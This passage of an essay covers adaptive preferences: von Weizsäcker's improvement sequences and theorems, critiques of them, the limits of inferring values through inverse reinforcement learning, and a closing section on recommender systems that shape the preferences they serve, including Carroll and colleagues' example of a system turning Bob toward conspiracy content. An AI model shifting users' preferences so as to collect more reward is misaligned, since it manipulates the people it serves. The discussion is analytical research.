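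The model also limits what opinion could be without the bonus. Suppose the two Gothenburg surveys accurately measured the same people, and only the bonus changed their votes. Then 33% preferred the charge under either regime, 50% preferred free roads under either regime, and 17% switched. If nobody had been used to either regime, between 33% and 50% would have preferred the charge, short of a majority. With Stockholm's figures of 34% and 68%, either side could have had a majority.

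These calculations assume that unadapted values exist and that only the bonus changes. If residents also learn about the charge, their original 5 and 6 may have been wrong, and the later vote deserves more weight than the model gives it. The model also doesn't settle whether an evaluator should count the bonus as a real benefit.

A politician who knew about the bonus could introduce a charge that was 1.9 worse than free roads, wait for people to get used to it, and then win a fair referendum. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to introduce an unpopular policy on the grounds that voters will approve of it afterwards, and he says his findings can't answer the question.

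## Judging an institution when the standard of judgement moves

In the two-regime model, a resident opposes a road charge while the roads are free and defends it once she is used to paying. An adviser can't just recommend the regime the resident wants, because her preference depends on which one is already in place.

Economists had noticed this problem by the 1950s, when John Harsanyi wrote about welfare under variable tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe him as grounding welfare in people's stated preferences rather than in an external principle, but the resident's stated preferences change over time. In the 1970s Herbert Gintis examined the problem in education, which can change what pupils want as well as what they know. A boy who hates reading at ten may love it at twenty, but by then his school has helped form the taste behind his approval.

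Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, thinks most economists held on to fixed preferences because they saw no other way to keep normative individualism, the principle of judging an economy only by the preferences of the individuals in it. An adviser who drops the assumption has at least six standards to choose from. This is what she would recommend for the resident in the model:

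| Standard | Should a city with free roads introduce the charge? | Should a city with the charge abolish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences before the change | No | No |
| Preferences after the change | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement of both | No answer | No answer |
| A path of steps, each accepted when taken | If such a path leads there | If such a path leads there |
| Meta-preferences | If she wants the tastes it would give her | If she wants the tastes it would give her |
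| A standard independent of preferences | If it does better by that standard | If it does better by that standard |

### Before, after or both

Asking people before a change respects those who have to agree to it, and the change cannot yet have influenced their preferences. But this standard favours whichever regime happened to come first. If two cities had identical residents, but one had introduced a charge thirty years ago through an accident of local politics, the adviser would tell each city to keep what it has. Von Weizsäcker considers the advice "stay put, wherever you are" and rejects it, because economists have traditionally looked for ways to improve people's lives.

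If the adviser judges by later preferences, she can credit a reform for what people discover by living with it. But she would recommend introducing the charge and then, once people were used to it, abolishing it. She would also favour institutions that are good at winning people over. If the city found a way to raise the bonus for being in force from 2 to 10, she could recommend a charge almost 10 worse than free roads.

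An adviser who waits for both sets of preferences to agree avoids these mistakes, but she will often have nothing to recommend. If preferences favour the status quo, anyone who wants the charge while the roads are free will still want it afterwards. Both sets therefore agree on a reform exactly when people want it in advance, and the adviser can never support one that people would come to like only after it was introduced. In practice, a city whose adviser has no answer keeps its current policy. Agreement can also be a poor guide, since a woman in Vasanti's position may accept her husband's abuse under both the old law and the new one.

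### Meta-preferences and independent standards

The adviser could instead ask the resident which tastes she would like to have. Perhaps she would vote against the charge today but wishes she minded less about leaving her car at home. Her meta-preference would then favour the charge.

But institutions can shape meta-preferences too, as with the obedient wife in Friedman's example. Von Weizsäcker objects that economists who rely on meta-preferences, among whom he counts Gary Becker and Amartya Sen, in a sense return to fixed preferences, because they assume that meta-preferences don't change. If meta-preferences do change, the adviser has the same problem with them as with preferences. Many residents also probably have no view about which tastes in transport they ought to have.

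A standard that doesn't depend on preferences stays fixed when tastes change. The adviser might compare journey times, air quality and road deaths, or what residents are able to do and be, as in the capability approach. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly holds that satisfying a preference someone has induced is not equivalent to flourishing. It associates flourishing with commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision.

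Besides the accusation of paternalism, the adviser faces the problem of how to weight different outcomes. To compare ten minutes saved with a €2 charge, she has to put a value on the time. If she uses what drivers would pay for it, her judgement again depends on their preferences. If she picks the weight herself, she relies on her own values, and she too grew up under particular institutions.

### Getting there in small steps

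Von Weizsäcker wants to rank the two regimes without an outside standard and without treating either set of tastes as the right one. The resident may refuse to jump from free roads to the charge but still be able to get there gradually, by steps that she welcomes when she takes them. If so, and if she could not return in the same way, he proposes that the charge is in a certain sense superior.

Suppose the charge can be anything from nothing to €2. As in the model, the resident's unadapted value is 5 for free roads and 6 for the €2 charge, and it rises steadily between them by 0.25 for every 50 cents. Suppose she also subtracts from the value of any charge she isn't used to half the square of the difference, in euros, between that charge and the one she pays now. A jump from nothing to €2 adds 1 to the unadapted value, but she subtracts 2, so she refuses. A step of 50 cents adds 0.25 and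 she subtracts only 0.125, so she accepts. If she has time to get used to each step, she will accept four in a row, reach €2, and then refuse any step back.

If the €2 charge has an unadapted value of 4 instead, the results reverse. A resident with free roads refuses even a small charge, while a resident who already pays €2 would refuse to abolish it all at once but would welcome four cuts of 50 cents. In both cases, only her votes on small changes show which regime has the higher unadapted value.

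This works because her resistance shrinks faster than the step does. If she marked a charge down by 1 for every euro of distance, she would still take 2 off for the jump to €2, but she would take 0.5 off for a 50-cent step that gains only 0.25. A one-cent step would be just as bad in proportion, so she would stay wherever she started, and the adviser would learn nothing from offering her steps. Loss aversion, which Eliasson suggested as an explanation for Stockholm, could easily produce this kind of resistance, because someone who gives losses extra weight may do so even when they are small.

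Real increases may also be unwelcome for other reasons, as those in Gothenburg and Stockholm seem to have been.

### Von Weizsäcker's definitions

To find out when the method works in general, von Weizsäcker treats each option as a basket of goods and assumes that a person's tastes depend only on what she has consumed. A basket *x* induces the tastes she settles into if she keeps consuming it, which are the *q*(*x*) of the moving measuring rod.

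Her preferences favour the status quo if, whenever she prefers *y* to *x* with tastes *q*(*x*), she also prefers *y* to *x* with tastes *q*(*y*). The same must hold when she finds *y* at least as good as *x*. For example, if a woman with such preferences lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after moving there. Someone whose tastes never change also meets this definition, so traditional welfare economics is a special case.

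An improvement sequence is a series of baskets in which a consumer prefers each basket to the one before it, judging by the tastes that the earlier basket induced. In the simplest version of the theory, which von Weizsäcker calls the classroom model, her tastes adjust fully to her consumption after one period. In a more realistic version, they change continuously.

He adds an "Improvement Axiom". Under this axiom, people who can either stay where they are or start an improvement sequence from there prefer the sequence, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. This holds provided they expect that no such sequence will bring them back to where they began. This is the only point at which he compares lives led with different tastes. In his 2005 paper he describes the axiom as a way of restricting meta-preferences to a minimum.

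That paper also explains why he compares each basket only with earlier ones. Suppose a shopper on a fixed budget gradually comes to like fish, so she buys a little more of it each year. By this year's tastes, this year's basket is better than last year's, but it is also better than next year's, which will have more fish than she wants now. If she judged next year's basket by this year's tastes, she would see a decline in a change she will make freely.

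### How accepted steps can run in a circle

An improvement sequence is a poor guide to progress if it can lead back to its starting point. This can easily happen with a novelty seeker. Elster's example is a man who longs for whichever of London and Paris he isn't in, so he can move back and forth forever and welcome every move. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "anti-adaptive". They violate the definition of adaptive preferences because the man prefers Paris to London before he moves there but not after.

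Meeting the definition isn't enough to prevent circles, however. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three options. If *x* is driving, *y* is taking the bus and *z* is cycling, a commuter might have these rankings:

| What she is used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (*x*) | Bus | Driving | Cycling |
| Bus (*y*) | Cycling | Bus | Driving |
| Cycling (*z*) | Driving | Cycling | Bus |

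Each row is a consistent ranking. As a driver she prefers the bus to driving, as a bus passenger she prefers cycling to the bus, and as a cyclist she prefers driving to cycling. Her preferences favour the status quo in the sense that she keeps each of these preferences after she switches. But if she takes her first choice each time, she goes from driving to the bus, then to cycling, and then back to driving, even though each switch is an improvement by her own preferences.

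The definition can't rule out this circle because it compares only two options at a time, and a circle can involve any number of them. Von Weizsäcker therefore needs further conditions.

### The two theorems

He first assumes that preferences are continuous, meaning that if someone prefers one basket to another, she still does after a small enough change in either basket or in her tastes. The second condition, non-satiation, is that she prefers a basket with more of everything, whatever her tastes.

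The third is regularity. An indifference curve joins all the baskets that someone finds equally good, so its slope shows how much of one good she would give up for a little more of another. With two goods, regularity means that the curves for two different tastes through the same basket either are identical or meet only at that basket. With more than two goods, the same must hold within any two-dimensional slice, and von Weizsäcker adds a condition he calls a triangle inequality. If an improvement sequence leads from *x* through *y* to *z*, then some mixture of *x* and *z* could replace *y*.

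**Theorem 1.** In the classroom model, if preferences are continuous, non-satiated and regular, and they favour the status quo, then no improvement sequence is circular.

The commuter example shows roughly why. Driving, the bus and cycling are separate options in the table. If she could mix them, the triangle condition would require some mixture of driving and cycling, say half of each, such that she would welcome a move from driving to the mixture and then a move from the mixture to cycling. Once she is used to the mixture, she prefers cycling to it, and because her preferences favour the status quo, she prefers the mixture to driving. So she prefers cycling to driving. When she then cycles all the time, this preference grows stronger, because with regular preferences of this kind, the more someone has had of a good, the more of it she wants. She therefore won't accept a move back to driving,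 which breaks the circle.

For longer sequences, von Weizsäcker takes the basket farthest from the plane containing the origin, the starting point and the end point, and replaces it with a mixture of the baskets just before and after it. By repeating this, he brings the whole sequence into the plane, where the result for two goods applies.

A much shorter proof works if we assume that scores are comparable between tastes and that a basket scores highest with the tastes it induces. The resident who accepts a 50-cent charge goes from 5 to 5.125 by her old tastes, and then to 5.25 as she gets used to it. The next step takes her to 5.375 and then to 5.5. Her score rises with each step and never falls while she adapts, so she can't return to 5. Economists who work only with rankings can't use this proof, which is why von Weizsäcker needs the harder one.

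**Theorem 2.** In the classroom model, suppose that preferences are continuous and non-satiated, that no improvement sequence is circular, and that what someone ends up buying on a given budget doesn't depend on the tastes she started with. Then there is a fixed function *V* such that *V*(*y*) is greater than *V*(*x*) if and only if an improvement sequence leads from *x* to *y*.

To see why, suppose a shopper has a fixed budget, faces fixed prices and starts with basket *x*. As her tastes change, so do her purchases, until she settles on basket *y*. She could have gone on buying *x*, so she preferred each change when she made it, and an improvement sequence leads from *x* to *y*. Her long-run choices therefore can't form a circle unless improvement sequences can. By a theorem of Paul Samuelson and Hendrik Houthakker, if choices never form a circle, a fixed utility function, here *V*, can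 represent them.

Her preferences therefore favour the status quo. If she prefers *y* to *x* while consuming *x*, she can move from *x* to *y* in one step. If she then preferred *x* while consuming *y*, a second step would take her back to *x* and complete a circle, which we have assumed cannot happen.

*Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) combines the theorems into the claim that all improvement sequences are acyclic "if and only if preferences are adaptive", in von Weizsäcker's sense of the word. This summary is convenient but slightly misleading, because the two directions have different conditions. The commuter, for example, has preferences that favour the status quo but still follows a cyclic improvement sequence.

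Von Weizsäcker proved an early result for two goods in 1971, and he recalls that many theorists thought it could not be extended to more. His open-access book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), gives the current version. For the model in which tastes change continuously, he proves that improvement sequences are acyclic if preferences are "smoothly adaptive", a special case of his general definition.

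### What the ordering is good for

If the conditions hold, the adviser has a consistent ranking of all the options even though tastes change. She doesn't need to choose between the tastes of 2012 and 2013, compare how satisfied people are under each, or draw up her own list of what makes a life go well. An adviser in a city with free roads and one in a city with a charge would agree on which regime ranks higher. Nobody could lead a resident down the ranking, or back to where she started, through a series of changes she accepts.

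The ranking also matters for cost-benefit analysis when a charge changes the value drivers put on their time. Von Weizsäcker argues that economists can keep their usual measures of benefit if they apply them to long-run demand, meaning what people buy after their tastes have settled. On this view, the adviser should not use the first week's response to a charge or a survey from the year before it.

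His theory also predicts that people will respond more to a change in price in the long run than at first, because they come to like what they have more of. Von Weizsäcker cites research on consumer demand, including a 1966 study by Houthakker and Lester Taylor, in which buying more of something in the past goes with wanting more of it now. This supports his assumption for ordinary goods, but is less helpful for institutions, which people usually can't buy in slightly larger or smaller amounts.

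The condition on long-run demand is also stricter than it looks. The resident who marks down a charge by 1 for every euro of distance never moves from where she starts, so her end point depends entirely on her initial tastes. No sequence leads from free roads to the charge or back, and the adviser cannot use the theorem to rank the two. Von Weizsäcker thinks that when the end point depends on the starting point, people are very likely to settle for something better than similar alternatives but not the best they could have. If loss aversion explains much of what happened in Stockholm and Gothenburg, the theorem may not apply to the cases where an adviser would most like to use it.

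### Whether the ordering deserves authority

A ranking can be consistent and still be a bad guide to what is good for people. Christoph Vanberg makes this point against von Weizsäcker in a published comment, *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*. He accepts that people often value what they have chosen before, but he doubts the Improvement Axiom. The axiom seems plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco.

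Suppose a woman who never drinks would refuse to start drinking a bottle of wine a day. She might still welcome a glass on Saturdays, then another on Sundays, and so on until she drinks a bottle a day and has the tastes to match. If she preferred each step, *V* ranks a bottle a day above sobriety. Yet if someone had described the whole sequence to her at the start, she might well have refused the first glass.

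Von Weizsäcker can reply that the axiom is then false of her, so he has no basis for calling the sequence an improvement. But the adviser can't learn this from *V*. The same numbers could describe a woman who works up from one piano lesson a week to playing every day, and it seems reasonable to begin the lessons but not the drinking. Spohn makes a similar argument in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, about models of how to decide when you foresee that your preferences will change. He holds that the economists' models all have the same form, and he gives two examples of it. Each example fits two situations where different strategies seem reasonable. If he is right, the models leave out something that matters to the decision.

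Vanberg also points out that the axiom introduces a new kind of preference. Elsewhere in the theory, people choose between baskets, but here they choose between whole sequences of baskets. If they can choose between sequences, he sees no clear reason for an economist to rank the baskets for them.

His most serious objection concerns what officials might do with the ranking. Suppose someone prefers *x* to *z*, but an improvement sequence leads from *x* through *y* to *z*. An official who takes *V* to show her true interests could conclude that she is wrong about *z* and force her directly to it, as a parent might force a child to play the piano. That would impose values on her, which von Weizsäcker set out to avoid. Carroll and colleagues report that Elster raised the problem of paternalism as early as 1979, when discussing von Weizsäcker's assumptions.

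The official could avoid force by offering the steps one at a time. In Gothenburg that might have meant a charge of a few kronor, a vote a year later on raising it, and so on. Residents would consent to each change as it happened. But they might foresee the later increases and reject the first step, and the official would have to accept that.

Vanberg thinks von Weizsäcker has to choose between two kinds of individualism. A utility individualist asks which option serves a person's interests, and needs a ranking to answer. A choice individualist holds that people should be allowed to choose, whatever their interests are. Von Weizsäcker often sounds like a choice individualist, as when he compares preferences to ballots in a secret election, which count regardless of why people cast them. But if choices are legitimate simply because people made them, an economist can respect them without any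 theorem, and it doesn't matter whether preferences favour the status quo.

Von Weizsäcker does use the theory for more than ranking options. He worries that people who favour the status quo will keep voting for it, and in *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (2017) he argues that without a market economy such preferences would lead to social stagnation. In a market, innovators can go ahead with a product that most people would have voted against. If customers later change their minds and accept it, he takes that as a sign that the product was an improvement.

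By his own ranking, though, later agreement doesn't establish that. In the case where the €2 charge has an unadapted value of 4, a resident who is used to it would vote against abolishing it, yet improvement sequences lead from the charge to free roads and not the other way. The charge therefore ranks lower under *V*, even though she agrees with it afterwards. A road charge also differs from a new phone in that a driver who dislikes it can't simply decline to buy it, but has to pay or change how she travels.

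The ranking works better when someone loses an option against her will. The fox didn't welcome losing the grapes, so his later indifference to them doesn't make the loss an improvement. If he would accept one grape today, two tomorrow and eventually the whole bunch, *V* ranks having the grapes above going without. The farmer would then have a reason to lower the vine, whatever she thinks of grapes.

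A person's acceptance of each step offers less protection when somebody else changes what she wants. Von Weizsäcker's theorems cover tastes that depend on a person's own consumption. He argues that imitating other people also fits his hypothesis, but a company that can alter tastes directly might make a customer welcome a step she would otherwise have refused. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) uses the term "manipulation externality" for the harm or benefit one agent causes by strategically changing another's preferences, and argues that welfare economics then needs a stable rule for selecting which preferences count. The customer's acceptance of each step can't be the whole rule if the company also produced that acceptance.

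## What adapted choices can and cannot tell a value learner

The farmer has watched the fox for years, so she may remember that he used to want the grapes. An AI system that infers people's values from their choices usually has less information. Its data show what each person chose, and sometimes the other options, but rarely how the person came to want it. This is a problem even if the system only observes people without influencing them.

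### Three foxes and one record

Suppose a camera films a fox walking past the vine on ten mornings, and he never eats a grape. He may dislike grapes, he may want them but be unable to reach them, or he may have stopped wanting them because he couldn't reach them.

To draw any conclusion from the film, a learner needs a model of how foxes choose. The usual model extends the formula for picking the better of two answers to any number of options, so that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, write it in roughly this form:

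P(*x* from *C*) = e^(β*r*(*x*)) / Σ e^(β*r*(*y*)).

Here *C* is the choice set, meaning everything the fox could have done, and the sum runs over every option *y* in it. The number β measures how reliably he picks options with higher rewards. When β is zero he chooses at random, and when it is very large he almost always picks the option with the highest reward.

Let β be 1, and suppose the learner considers two possibilities: grapes are worth 1 more to the fox than walking on, or 1 less. If he can reach the grapes, he walks on 27% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, so ten mornings without a grape are about 22,000 times as likely if he dislikes grapes as if he likes them. But if he can only walk on, he does so every time whatever he likes, and the film gives no evidence about his preference. A learner that wrongly includes the grapes in his choice set will therefore become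 almost certain that he dislikes them.

People can also fail to consider an available option. Freedman and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she never notices the cheaper packet beside them. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

In their simulations, the robot's mistakes about which options the person had often did no harm, because its best plan stayed the same. The harm was greatest when the option that would have been best for the person was one the robot wrongly thought she had, and she also had options the robot didn't know about. In extreme cases the robot came to believe the opposite of the truth.

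Correcting the choice set prevents this mistake, but it doesn't distinguish a fox who still wants the grapes from one who has stopped wanting them, because both walk on every morning while the vine is out of reach.

### What choices leave open

To represent adaptation, we can add a preference state, *z*, to the model. The reward of an option becomes *r*(*x*, *z*), and the state changes with what the fox could choose and what he did choose:

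next *z* = *f*(*z*, *C*, *x*).

If *z* responds to the choice set *C*, the fox can adapt in Elster's sense. If it responds to his choice *x*, he can form habits or learn from what he eats. The two effects are hard to separate when an option is missing, because a fox who can't reach the grapes doesn't eat them. He might lose his taste for them because they are out of reach, or because he hasn't eaten any for a year. To tell which, a learner would need data on foxes who could have eaten grapes all year and happened not to.

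Even when preferences never change, choices alone don't show how strong they are. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour in this kind of model depends only on the reward multiplied by β. If a woman starts choosing a new café 38% of the time instead of 27%, she may like it more, or she may be choosing more carelessly (a lower β). Carelessness can only move her towards 50%, though, so if she later picks the café 73% of the time, her ranking must have changed.

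The probabilities also depend only on differences between rewards, so researchers often fix the reward of one option in advance. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a model built this way can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. They describe a study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of serial fiction, which set the reward for quitting at zero. Suppose a reader wouldn't have missed the story after one chapter but would be miserable without it after forty. Quitting has become worse for her, but a model that fixes its reward at zero can only represent the change as a higher reward for reading the next chapter.

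Beliefs also make it harder to infer rewards from choices. In a problem with three situations and two actions, the learner observes three choice probabilities, but by Rawat and Rust's count, the person's rewards, beliefs and patience together contain 22 unknowns. Researchers usually reduce that number by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate. Sometimes they can instead treat the reward as known and estimate the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work that did this with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win, to estimate what the players believed about their serves.

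Finally, a learner can't tell how much of an option's appeal lies in what it leads to. If *r* fits someone's behaviour, so does any reward function of the form

*r*′(*s*, *x*) = *r*(*s*, *x*) + δE[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*),

where *s* is her present situation, *s*′ is the next one, δ is the weight she gives to the future, and *h* assigns any number at all to each situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no amount of data from the same environment removes this ambiguity. A woman who practises scales every evening may enjoy scales, or she may hate them and look forward to playing well. Only if practice stopped improving her playing would the two explanations predict different behaviour. For the same reason, someone who tries an unfamiliar option may not like it yet, but may expect to grow fond of it.

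### A new option

Suppose a woman has always had option *a*, and a new option *c* becomes available. At first she values *c* 1 unit less than *a*, so with β at 1 she chooses *a* about 73% of the time. Each of the first four times she tries *c*, its value to her rises by 0.5 relative to *a*.

| Times she has tried *c* | Value of *c* minus value of *a* | Chance that she chooses *c* next |
|---|---|---|
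| 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% |

She needs about ten choices, on average, to try *c* four times. If the system withdraws any option she declines the first three times it is offered, there is a 39% chance that *c* will disappear before she tries it. The data will then fit a settled preference for *a*, and her later choices will not contradict that interpretation.

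Continuing to offer *c* isn't enough if the learner assumes that rewards are fixed. Suppose she chooses *c* in four of her first ten choices. If the learner fits a single reward for each option to all ten choices, it estimates the reward of *c* at about 0.4 below that of *a*, although she now values *c* at 1 above *a*.

A learner that allows for change would eventually estimate her current ranking correctly, but it couldn't explain the change. Perhaps *c* suited her all along, and she underestimated it by 2 until four trials corrected her. Or perhaps she was right that it didn't suit her, and the trials gave her a taste for it. Both accounts imply the same probabilities after every possible sequence of choices, so a longer record would not help. Carroll and colleagues' model has a similar gap, because it combines beliefs, emotions and preferences in a single changing state.

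The difference matters when *c* disappears early. If it suited her all along, she has lost something she would have enjoyed, but if the trials would have created the taste, she may have lost nothing she had any reason to want at the time. She may also have had no settled view of *c* before she tried it. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes preferences most often when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain.

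Pooling data from many people can make it look as if trying *c* changes tastes when it doesn't. Suppose nobody's preferences ever change, but half the population choose *c* 73% of the time and the other half choose it 27% of the time. Of those who pick *c* on the first day, 61% will pick it again on the second, compared with 39% of those who started with *a*. The first choice only reveals which half a person probably belongs to, much as Ann's choice of poster revealed which of her ratings was too low.

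### Preferences and rationality

So far we have assumed that people choose by the exponential formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without knowing how rational someone is. They explain her behaviour with a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all her rationality and biases. They also suppose the learner already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help.

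"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" finds that any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always some planner that would produce that behaviour when given that reward, even if it is one that ignores the reward. A commuter who takes the bus every morning may like the bus and choose well, or hate it and choose as badly as possible.

The second explanation is absurd, but Occam's razor doesn't exclude it if we measure simplicity as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Turning "likes the bus and does what is best" into "hates the bus and does what is worst" only requires reversing two signs, so the programs are about equally long. It is simpler still to say that the commuter has no preferences and just behaves as she does. A realistic account of her wants and biases would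 probably need a longer program than that, although this is a conjecture. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language.

A learner therefore needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and it can't derive these from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

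Adaptation makes it harder to separate rewards from rationality. The resident described earlier valued free roads at 5 and a road charge at 6, and added a bonus of 2 to whichever was in force. If the bonus belongs in her reward function, her preferences change when the charge arrives. If it belongs in her planner, she preferred the charge all along, and a bias towards the familiar made her vote against it. Her votes are the same either way. The dispute between Elster and the utilitarians over the fox is partly about whether this kind of change belongs in the reward function or the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that behaviour can't settle that question.

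But adaptation would be a problem even if engineers knew exactly how people choose. They could infer the resident's present ranking from her present choices, but not the ranking she would have had in a city with a different history. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their framework can include a person's whole history in her situation, so one fixed reward function could assign grapes a high value after one life and a low value after another. Formally, adaptation is therefore a special case of their problem. In practice, engineers also have to assume what people would choose after lives they haven't led, since nobody has observed those choices.

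*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system to infer rewards from behaviour, using tasks where the rewards are already known or people can label them. This could teach the system about common biases, such as overconfidence. It is less useful for adapted preferences, because a fox who labels his own rewards will give grapes a low score if he no longer wants them.

### Evidence that would help

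With more evidence, a value learner can tell the three foxes apart, at least in simple cases. Suppose the vine was within reach last year but grew too tall this year, and the farmer then lowers it.

| | Dislikes grapes | Can't reach them | Stopped wanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | Left them | Ate them | Ate them |
| While the vine is too tall | Eats none | Eats none | Eats none |
| Reason he gives | They are sour | They are too high | They are sour |
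| When the farmer lowers it | Leaves them | Eats them | Leaves them, at least at first |

Varying the options is the most direct method. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch that a learner can recover rewards, up to a constant, by observing someone in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. This would help with the woman who practises scales, but the proof requires her rewards to be the same in both environments, and they may differ if she adapts. If a city lifts a toll for a single day, commuters' preferences have little time to change, so their choices that day are good evidence of what they want now, but not of what they would want after a year without the toll.

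A history of someone's choices from before and after a change can show that their ranking moved, and when. It can't show why if something else happened at the same time. The fox who ate grapes last year and leaves them now may have adapted, or he may have eaten a bad one from another vine. People who grew up under a constraint have no record from before it, and any earlier record that does exist reflects the previous institution. Repetition would help, because if a desire fades and returns several times along with the option, coincidence is unlikely. But people who hide a desire they never lost, as Breakey describes, would produce the same pattern.

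Asking a fox why he leaves the grapes will identify the one who can't reach them, because he will say so. But the fox who dislikes grapes and the one who has stopped wanting them will both call them sour. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the odds are identical.

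In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of people, but some of them wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views. A choice between two answers wouldn't have revealed these differences. However, people wrote only about 40 words each, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as "top of mind" preferences, probably influenced by the media and by people's familiarity with AI. Someone who has given up hoping for something is also unlikely to mention it in such a short answer.

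Comparing groups with different options can show how people might have chosen if their own options had been different. If researchers assign the options at random, as officials did with council seats in West Bengal, the groups should start out alike. To study option *c*, researchers could have one group try it four times and give another group only an accurate description from people who had done so. If the description alone makes people choose *c* more often, learning explains some of the change in choices after trying it. If it doesn't, people may need to try *c* before they like it, or they may not have believed the description.

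Such experiments can also test whether a learner needs a preference state. Rawat and Rust describe field experiments in which researchers estimated people's rewards from a control group and accurately predicted how a treatment group would behave. When this works, it is reasonable to treat preferences as fixed for the length of the experiment. But it provides little evidence about people who live under an institution for thirty years, and cities rarely assign institutions at random.

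### Where the data come from

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives adaptive preferences as one reason not to align AI with the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. It adds that such behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people face in real life, and that the data may reflect entrenched discrimination. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also lists adaptive preferences among the reasons revealed preferences aren't enough.

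Recent technical work on value learning mostly estimates what people want now. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer how much weight each agent gives to different values, and test their method on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a network based on Shanghai's. These weights describe how a driver trades comfort against speed. They would be the same for a driver who never cared about comfort and for one who stopped caring because she couldn't afford it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) acknowledges a related limit. If people don't choose the way a model assumes, the model still yields a well-defined reward function, but it may not be theirs.

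Institutions affect the choices that a value learner observes. Rawat and Rust's survey describes what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate which routes people prefer, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%. These trips are good evidence for recommending a route tomorrow, but they include no choices of roads or cycle paths that cities never built, and some drivers may have stopped wanting those roads and paths.

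The other example is from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danes' preferences under that tax, then predicted that most people would be better off if the government cut it and taxed petrol more heavily. But the prediction assumes those preferences would stay the same under the new taxes. If high prices have led some Danes to lose interest in owning a car, a lower tax might slowly revive that interest, and the estimates would miss the extra demand.

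Feedback on chatbots has the same weakness. Someone comparing two answers can choose only from what the model produced, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that she can't express a preference nobody prompted. They also note that the people who give feedback are often crowdworkers, technology workers and students, who don't represent the world's population. A more representative sample would correct that, but the people in it would still have adapted to their own circumstances.

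Chatbots also learn from text before anyone gives them feedback, and a model trained to predict text reproduces the biases in it. Suppose no woman in some region expects the police to come when her husband hits her. Few women there will write that the police ought to come, so a system trained on their letters will have little evidence that they want this. Collecting more letters from the same region would make the system more confident that they don't want the police to come. Letters from a region where the police do come would be more informative, though engineers would have to assume that women in the two places would want similar things if they had similar options.

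## Systems that shape the preferences they are trained to satisfy

A video site can change its users' preferences, because it chooses what they see as well as recording what they click. If a month of recommended videos gives a man a taste for sailing, his clicks will look much like those of someone who has always loved boats. The site will then correctly infer that he likes sailing and recommend more of it.

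### A model in which preferences can change

Engineers usually describe such a system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. The system searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over a number of steps called the horizon.

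Carroll and colleagues extend this model to people whose evaluations change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

*M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*⟩.

*S* and *A* are the states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person might be in, and *R* gives a separate reward function for each. *T* gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), so an action can change the world, the person or both.

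A person's cognitive state θ includes her beliefs, her moods and anything else that affects how she evaluates what the system does, so θ can change without her preferences changing. The commuter's θ would change, for example, if she simply learned that the bus was faster than she had thought.

In an ordinary decision process, the best policy is the one that collects the most reward. Here each cognitive state may favour a different policy, and nothing in the model determines which state's evaluation counts, so engineers have to decide that when they choose what to train the system to maximise.

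### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a believer, and if it stops, he goes back to his old self. These are the rewards at each step:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Bob now wants the system never to show him this content, even if he becomes a believer. If he did become one, he would want the system always to show it to him, even if he later stopped believing.

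One natural objective is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θₜ).

| Horizon | Total if the system never shows the content | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
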